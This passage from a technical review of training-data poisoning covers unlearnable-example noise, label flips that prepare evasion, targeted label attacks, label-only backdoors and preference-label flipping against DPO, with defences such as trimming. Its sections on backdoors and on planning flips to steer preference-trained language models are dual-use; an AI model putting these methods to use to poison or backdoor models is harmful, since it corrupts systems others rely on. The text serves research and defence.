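This attack produces the low training loss and high test loss usually expected of label contamination, but without any wrong labels. The pattern is better seen as a sign that the training data no longer match the test data. The η limit doesn't restrict this attack, because η is zero and all the damage comes from the difference between training inputs and new ones. The objective also resembles ALFA's, since the attacker seeks a good fit to the altered data and relies on the model failing on other data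 as a result.

The two attacks behave very differently when the attacker controls only part of the data. Huang and colleagues altered a share of the CIFAR-10 images and compared a network trained on everything with one trained on the unaltered images alone:

| Images altered | Trained on all images | Trained on unaltered images only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
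| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | – |

Adding the altered images never reduced accuracy. They contribute little, but they don't conflict with the unaltered ones, and a fifth of the data was enough to train a fairly good classifier. An attacker can do serious damage by flipping 20% of the labels because flipped labels conflict with the labels of nearby examples.

Ordinary evasion noise makes a weaker training attack. Huang and colleagues computed loss-raising noise for each image in 20 steps and found that a network still learned well from the altered images. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) reports that later researchers got such noise to work as a training attack by running 250 steps.

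Later research has found several ways around the protection. Huang and colleagues had already found that adversarial training restored accuracy to 79%. To counter this, *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) used noise that minimises the adversarial training loss instead of the ordinary one. According to *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), newer defences that clean the images before training can defeat this and other existing methods. The protection isn't always lost completely. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, which is 21.5% lower than with the original images.

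Starting from a pretrained network is an even simpler way around the noise. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet. With Huang and colleagues' noise, it reached 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 84.1% with clean images. On CIFAR-100 the noise made almost no difference, at 55.5% against 55.7%. The network already had useful features, so it didn't have to rely on the shortcut. Li and colleagues then designed noise that pushes a pretrained network towards a wrong class whatever the image shows, which lowered accuracy to 14.4% on CIFAR-10 and 20.8% on CIFAR-100.

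Researchers disagree about why the noise works. One explanation is that it gives the network a shortcut so simple that a linear classifier could use it. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) object that linear classifiers trained on such images still reach over 30% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, while deep networks can fall to 10%, and that a linear classifier can't easily separate some effective noise. They propose that the noise works by reducing the statistical dependence between the features a network computes from clean images and from altered ones. Across the methods they compared, larger reductions mostly went with larger drops in accuracy (rank correlation 0.78).

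### Wrong labels that make evasion easier

Label contamination can also make evasion easier. Suppose a very flexible classifier memorises a flipped label at 9 by predicting −1 at exactly 9 and +1 everywhere around it. A new input will almost never be exactly 9, so the ordinary test error is practically zero. But an evasion attacker can move any nearby input, such as 8.7, to 9 and get the wrong class.

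Sanyal and colleagues prove that this can affect nearly all the data. Suppose the inputs fall into 100 small, equally likely regions, each containing a single class, and each training label has a 5% chance of being wrong. With about 18,400 training examples, there is a 99% chance that every region contains at least one wrong label. Any classifier that fits all the labels then makes a mistake somewhere in every region. An attacker who can move an input anywhere within its region can therefore always cause an error, so the adversarial error is 100% even if the ordinary test error is zero.

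They saw a milder version of this in an experiment with two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, which they copied 4,000 times with random pixel noise. When there was enough noise for the network to memorise flipped labels, the test error stayed close to zero over a range of flip rates while the adversarial error jumped. Most of the successful evasions were close to mislabelled training examples. Far fewer evasions succeeded earlier in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

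*A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) removes the assumption about single-class regions. It shows that, with enough data, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels has an adversarial error of at least 25%, provided the inputs lie in a bounded region. The number of examples required grows with the number of small balls needed to cover that region, and for MNIST it can exceed 10⁷⁸⁴, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that the guarantee cannot be much improved without assumptions about the data or the learner. They suspect that real networks spread each wrong label over a larger area than necessary, especially in directions where no training data lie.

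Scattered label flips raise ordinary test error the least, because the correct labels around them outnumber them. But they make evasion easier, because they put a wrong label close to many of the inputs an attacker might alter. Paleka and Sanyal prove that random flips can cause at least half the adversarial error of the worst possible poisoning, if the evasion attacker may move inputs twice as far and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor.

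Human labelling mistakes reduced robustness less than random label flips at the same rate. On a version of CIFAR-10 where people had mislabelled about 9% of the images, a network that fitted every label was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. The human mistakes tended to fall on unusual images, which have few others nearby.

Sanyal and colleagues point out that an attacker could plant wrong labels to prepare for later evasion without hurting test accuracy. The training loss and the ordinary test loss would both be low, and only a test with altered inputs would reveal the damage.

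## Attackers who want particular errors

An attacker who plants wrong labels to prepare for later evasion has no use for a high test loss, because if the model visibly fails, its owner will look for the cause and retrain it. Other label attackers also benefit from a few particular mistakes and need the model to stay good enough for people to keep using it. For example, the spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" wanted the filter to let their mail through but otherwise keep working.

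### Two kinds of aim

Zhao and colleagues call an attack an availability attack if it aims to lower the model's accuracy in general, and an integrity attack if it aims at the predictions for inputs that the attacker has picked out. If those inputs make up a share p of the test data, then

test error = p · (error on the chosen inputs) + (1 − p) · (error on all other inputs).

An availability attacker wants a high overall test error. An integrity attacker wants the error to be close to 100% on targeted inputs and close to its value before the attack on all others, so the overall test error should rise by at most p, the fraction of test inputs that are targeted.

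If the attacker in the ten-input example only wants the learner to predict −1 for the input 6, it can flip that one label. This moves the cut from after 5 to after 6, which fits S′ perfectly and makes one clean error. An availability attacker with two flips would flip 7 and 8 instead and cause three clean errors, but the integrity attacker does better to leave the second flip unused.

### Turning the learner towards a chosen classifier

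The attacker described by Zhao and colleagues starts from a target classifier f*, which can be any rule that assigns one of two classes to each input. The learner may be unable to reproduce that rule exactly, so the attacker labels a set of inputs with f* and trains a linear classifier on them. Its weights, w*, stand in for the target. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise over z: cos(w, w*) = w·w* / (‖w‖ ‖w*‖)

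subject to: w results from training on S′, and S′ has at most B flipped labels.

Here w includes the shift b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of weights point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Only the direction matters, because scaling all the weights doesn't move the boundary.

General failure is a special case in which the attacker learns w* from S with every label reversed. For an SVM, w* is the original weight vector with its signs changed, because the hinge loss of f on a reversed label, max(0, 1 + y f(x)), equals the loss of −f on the correct label, and f and −f have the same complexity penalty. Turning the learner's weight vector towards w* therefore means turning it as far as possible from its original direction, which was also the aim of the earlier attack alfa-tilt.

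The cosine is another surrogate for the damage, and it depends on the point from which we measure the inputs. Flipping 6 and 7 in the ten-input example changes the linear SVM's score from 2x − 11 to 2x − 15, and the angle between the two sets of weights is less than 3 degrees. If we measure the inputs from their midpoint, 5.5, the scores become 2u and 2u − 4 and the angle is 63 degrees, although the classifiers and their errors are the same.

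Zhao and colleagues use projected gradient ascent to choose the flips. Each switch zᵢ can take any value from 0 to 1 and starts at a random value. In every round, the attacker estimates how a small increase in each zᵢ would change the cosine, then moves all the values a step in the direction that raises the cosine. The projection step cuts the values back to the allowed range and shrinks them until their sum is within the budget. The attacker then flips the labels with the largest values, retrains the classifier and starts the next round.

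Estimating how a label affects the trained weights is the difficult part. An SVM's weights can be written as w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ′ xᵢ, and the method treats the αᵢ as fixed, although retraining would change them. An example with αᵢ = 0 therefore seems to have no influence, even if flipping its label and retraining would change the weights a lot. Zhao and colleagues ran the search 50 times and kept the best result, which probably compensates for some of these errors.

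Integrity attacks were tested only on 100 artificial points in two dimensions. Flipping 20 labels brought the decision boundaries of five different models very close to the target. The flipped points formed two clusters, mostly at the edges of the data.

The experiments on real data were all availability attacks. Projected gradient ascent damaged a linear SVM more than ALFA or the best of 50 random draws did. On W8a, a data set of 10,000 examples, it lowered accuracy from 90% to 30% by flipping 30% of the labels. This is accuracy on the training inputs, so the η limit applies, and the SVM must have fit S′ poorly. If the 30% accuracy refers to the original labels, the SVM got 70% of them wrong and left at least 40% of the labels in S′ unfitted. If it refers to the poisoned labels, the SVM left 70% unfitted.

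### Attacking a model the attacker can't see

An attacker who doesn't know which model the learner uses can plan the flips against a substitute and hope that they also work on the real one. Zhao and colleagues planned attacks against five substitutes, flipped 30% of the labels, and trained eight kinds of model on the result. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, for two of the substitutes and six of the victims:

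| Data set | Substitute | Linear SVM | Logistic regression | RBF SVM | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | linear SVM | 40 | 55 | 49 | 68 | 70 | 39 |
| Australian | RBF SVM | 82 | 78 | 55 | 64 | 70 | 48 |
| Spambase | linear SVM | 45 | 47 | 55 | 68 | 70 | 35 |
| Spambase | RBF SVM | 83 | 81 | 54 | 71 | 71 | 78 |
| Skin | linear SVM | 56 | 59 | 58 | 71 | 70 | 56 |
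| Skin | RBF SVM | 94 | 90 | 38 | 76 | 69 | 58 |

Linear substitutes worked best. On Spambase, label flips planned against a linear SVM damaged an RBF SVM almost as much as flips planned against the RBF SVM itself, but flips planned against the RBF SVM left linear models with over 80% accuracy. This is probably because a straight boundary moves only if wrong labels dominate a large region, which misleads flexible models too. An attack on an RBF SVM can succeed by putting many small bends in its boundary, and a straight boundary can't bend that way.

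We can learn little about transfer from the nearest-neighbour results. Across all five substitutes and three data sets, 14 of the 15 accuracies were between 69% and 71%. The one-neighbour rule fits every label in S′, so it would score 70% on the original training labels whichever 30% the attacker flipped.

### A rare class can fail unnoticed

The share p can be very small if the attacker wants to hide one rare class. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, studied a small network that identifies vehicles by sound. The data were about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, in six classes, of which cars made up 84.4% and trucks 2.7%. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings (0.5% of the data) as cars before training. The network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, averaged over three runs, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

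Overall accuracy is the accuracy on each class, weighted by that class's share of the test data. If an attack changes only the accuracy on trucks, then

fall in overall accuracy = p · (truck accuracy before − truck accuracy after).

The bracket can't exceed 1, so mistakes on a class that makes up 3% of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 points. The drop is that large only if the model recognised every member of the class before the attack and none afterwards. This limit holds for any model, but an attack that also causes mistakes on other classes can exceed it. Dahme incorrectly presents it as a limit for any attack as well.

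Average loss has no such limit, because cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If the poisoned network gave "truck" a probability of 0.001 for every truck, each would have a loss of 6.9, and together they would add about 0.19 to the average test loss. A defender who tracks test loss might therefore notice an attack they would miss by tracking only accuracy.

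The experiment is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. The attacker flipped 48 of the roughly 182 truck labels in the training set, about 26%, and so needed access to a large part of that class, but about three quarters of the truck labels were still correct. A learner that minimised training errors, and made none before the attack, could make at most 96 errors against the original labels after 48 flips. Failing on 95.7% of the training trucks would mean making about 174 errors.

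The unchanged accuracy is also puzzling. Dahme reports that the clean network almost never classified trucks as cars. If it classified them correctly, misclassifying 95.7% of them after the attack should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points. Perhaps the attacked network improved on other classes by chance, or perhaps the clean network already confused trucks with something other than cars. A network that always answered "car" would score 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the attacked network. Increasing the number of flipped labels to 96 did not change the results for trucks, and the results for a third setting list 192 flips, more than the number of truck recordings available.

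The practical advice doesn't depend on these figures. A defender who measures accuracy separately for each class, on correctly labelled recordings, would see that the model no longer recognises trucks. Dahme also recommends signing the label files cryptographically so that later edits can be detected. This helps against tampering in storage, but an annotator who gives false labels from the start would produce a validly signed file.

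### Backdoors made from labels alone

A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it predict the class the attacker wants. A backdoor makes p even smaller, because inputs containing the trigger hardly ever occur unless the attacker creates them. Attackers usually install a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training images and giving them false labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that false labels on unaltered images can be enough.

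Their attacker maximises

(success rate on images with the trigger) + λ · (accuracy on ordinary test images),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. Ordinary accuracy has a plus sign here, so this attacker wants a low test loss on clean images. The method first trains a model with a conventional backdoor. It then looks for labels that would make training on clean images resemble the training of that model, and flips the labels where the preference for a wrong class is strongest.

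These are the results for a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10, with faint stripes across the image as the trigger:

| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Accuracy on ordinary images | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.38% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.26% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.09% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.73% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.68% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.87% | 99.8% |

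At 1,000 flips, the backdoor works almost every time and ordinary accuracy is 1.7 points lower. At every setting, the drop in accuracy is slightly smaller than the fraction of labels flipped, which is about the drop random flips would cause in a network that fits all its labels. Attackers who chose flips at random within one class, or by how closely an image resembled the trigger, needed roughly ten times as many to produce a working backdoor, and accuracy dropped quickly.

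The attack's success rate depends heavily on the trigger. When the trigger changed only three pixels, 1,500 flips produced a success rate of 29.9%. Dey and Islam repeated the experiment with the striped trigger and 1,500 flips, and got 99.7%. With a small high-contrast patch as the trigger, they got 32.4%, whereas Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9%.

The backdoor depends on the network learning from the wrong labels, so low training loss is part of how it works. The loss on ordinary test images stays close to its clean value, because only images with the trigger have a high loss and a normal test set contains none. As in evasion, the attacker has to alter an input after training, but the flipped labels have already trained the model to respond to that change.

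A teacher model's outputs can also carry a backdoor. Jha and colleagues trained a student network on the predictions of a teacher with a conventional backdoor, and the attack succeeded on the student only 0.2% of the time. The backdoor did pass to the student when they optimised the teacher's probabilities to transfer it.

### Preference labels

Some training labels compare two answers instead of naming a class. Developers of language models collect these preference labels by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. An attacker flips one by swapping the winner and the loser.

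Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on these comparisons. It starts from a reference model and raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. For a comparison in which answer A beat answer B, let

z = β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))],

where π gives the probabilities under the model in training, π₀ gives those under the reference model, and β is a fixed setting. The loss is −log σ(z), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is small if the model has moved towards A and large if it has moved towards B.

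Swapping A and B turns z into −z. Since σ(−z) = e⁻ᶻ σ(z), the new loss is −log σ(z) + z, so a flip adds z to the loss. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, changes by the gradient of z. The slope of the loss with respect to z rises by 1, from −0.12 to 0.88 at z = 2 and from −0.73 to 0.27 at z = −1.

Yang, Xu and Lai used this property to plan attacks in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (May 2026). RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and "offline" means that people gave the feedback before training began. They studied log-linear models, which score each answer with a weighted sum of fixed features. The value z then changes linearly with the weights θ, so its gradient is always βv, where v is the difference between the features of A and B. Each flip therefore adds a vector to the gradient that stays the same throughout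 training.

This removes the inner level of the bilevel problem. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at the weights θ†, and g† is the gradient of the clean objective there. With a complexity penalty, the objective has a single minimum, where the gradient is zero. The attacker needs a set of flips that satisfies

g† + Σ βvᵢ = 0, summed over the flipped comparisons,

and can check any set by addition, without retraining. Finding the smallest set is still NP-hard in general, and sometimes no set works. There is also a minimum number of flips. If no answer's features have a length above 1, each flip moves the gradient by at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a gradient of length 30, that is 150.

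Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set built from Reddit posts. They picked 7 of 50 comparisons, calculated the total gradient change that flipping them would cause, and gave the search methods only that total. Both methods recovered exactly those seven flips. The greedy method took about 0.0001 seconds, and the other, which uses techniques from lattice problems, took 0.7 seconds.

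Training on the flipped data moved the model's answer probabilities by 0.224 from those of the clean model, measured as a sum of absolute differences. In the Stanford experiments, models trained on recovered flips were about 0.012 from the intended target. However, the researchers had built each target from a known set of flips, so a solution always existed. The experiments show that the search works under that condition, but an attacker who starts from the behaviour they want may find that no set of flips within their limit produces it.

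### Defending preference data

The same researchers tested defences in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026). They trained log-linear models on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford data and flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, where a flip changes the gradient most, or with the greedy method to reach a target.

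The third attack's target was the clean model's weights reflected through those of the reference model. Training would end there if every preference were reversed, because reversing all the labels turns every z into −z. The researchers call this attack targeted, but its target is the same one Zhao and colleagues use for general failure.

Their main defence, trimming, removes the comparisons whose flips could change the gradient most. A flip changes the gradient by an amount of size β‖v‖, which is the same whether or not someone has already flipped the label, so the attacker can't disguise it. The defender has to guess how many comparisons to remove, and here the guess was exactly right. The table shows how far each model is from one trained on clean data, measured by KL divergence over 100 candidate answers per prompt, where zero means identical probabilities.

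| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest gradient change | Flips aimed at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with a penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Flips aimed at a target moved plain DPO seven times as far as the same number of random flips. Trimming almost undid the second attack, since it removed exactly the comparisons the attacker had flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and trimming clean data has an effect of the same size. Trimming alone did worse than no defence against the aimed attack. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with many correct ones.

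The correction for random noise was the best method against random flips and the worst against aimed ones. It assumes that each label is wrong with a known probability ε, and adjusts the loss so that the errors cancel on average. Because a flip adds z to the loss, we can simplify the adjusted loss to

−log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

At ε = 30%, the extra term is −0.75z, which rewards the model for more strongly following every label it receives. With random flips, 70% of the observed labels are still correct, and the extra term exactly offsets the average effect of the errors. If an attacker chooses flips that all push the model in the same direction, the extra term amplifies their effect.

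The penalty keeps the weights close to those of the reference model, which limits how far any attack can move them but also limits what the model learns from correct labels. With no attack, the penalty moved the model 0.069 away from plain DPO. WDPO, an existing method designed for changes in the data distribution, came closest to the clean model under the aimed attack, but it was 0.096 away even with no attack. In smaller experiments on three data sets, the penalty did more harm than good when the attacker flipped only 5% of the labels.

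These distances don't measure whether the answers got worse. The models are also much simpler than the language models people use, because training changes only the weights on fixed text features. In a full network, the vector that a flip adds to the gradient changes as the network learns, so neither the attacker nor the defender can calculate it once in advance. Yang and colleagues tried a small nonlinear model on the same kind of features, with 30% of the labels flipped. Trimming alone again did worse than plain DPO (0.297 against 0.213), and trimming with a penalty did better (0.115).
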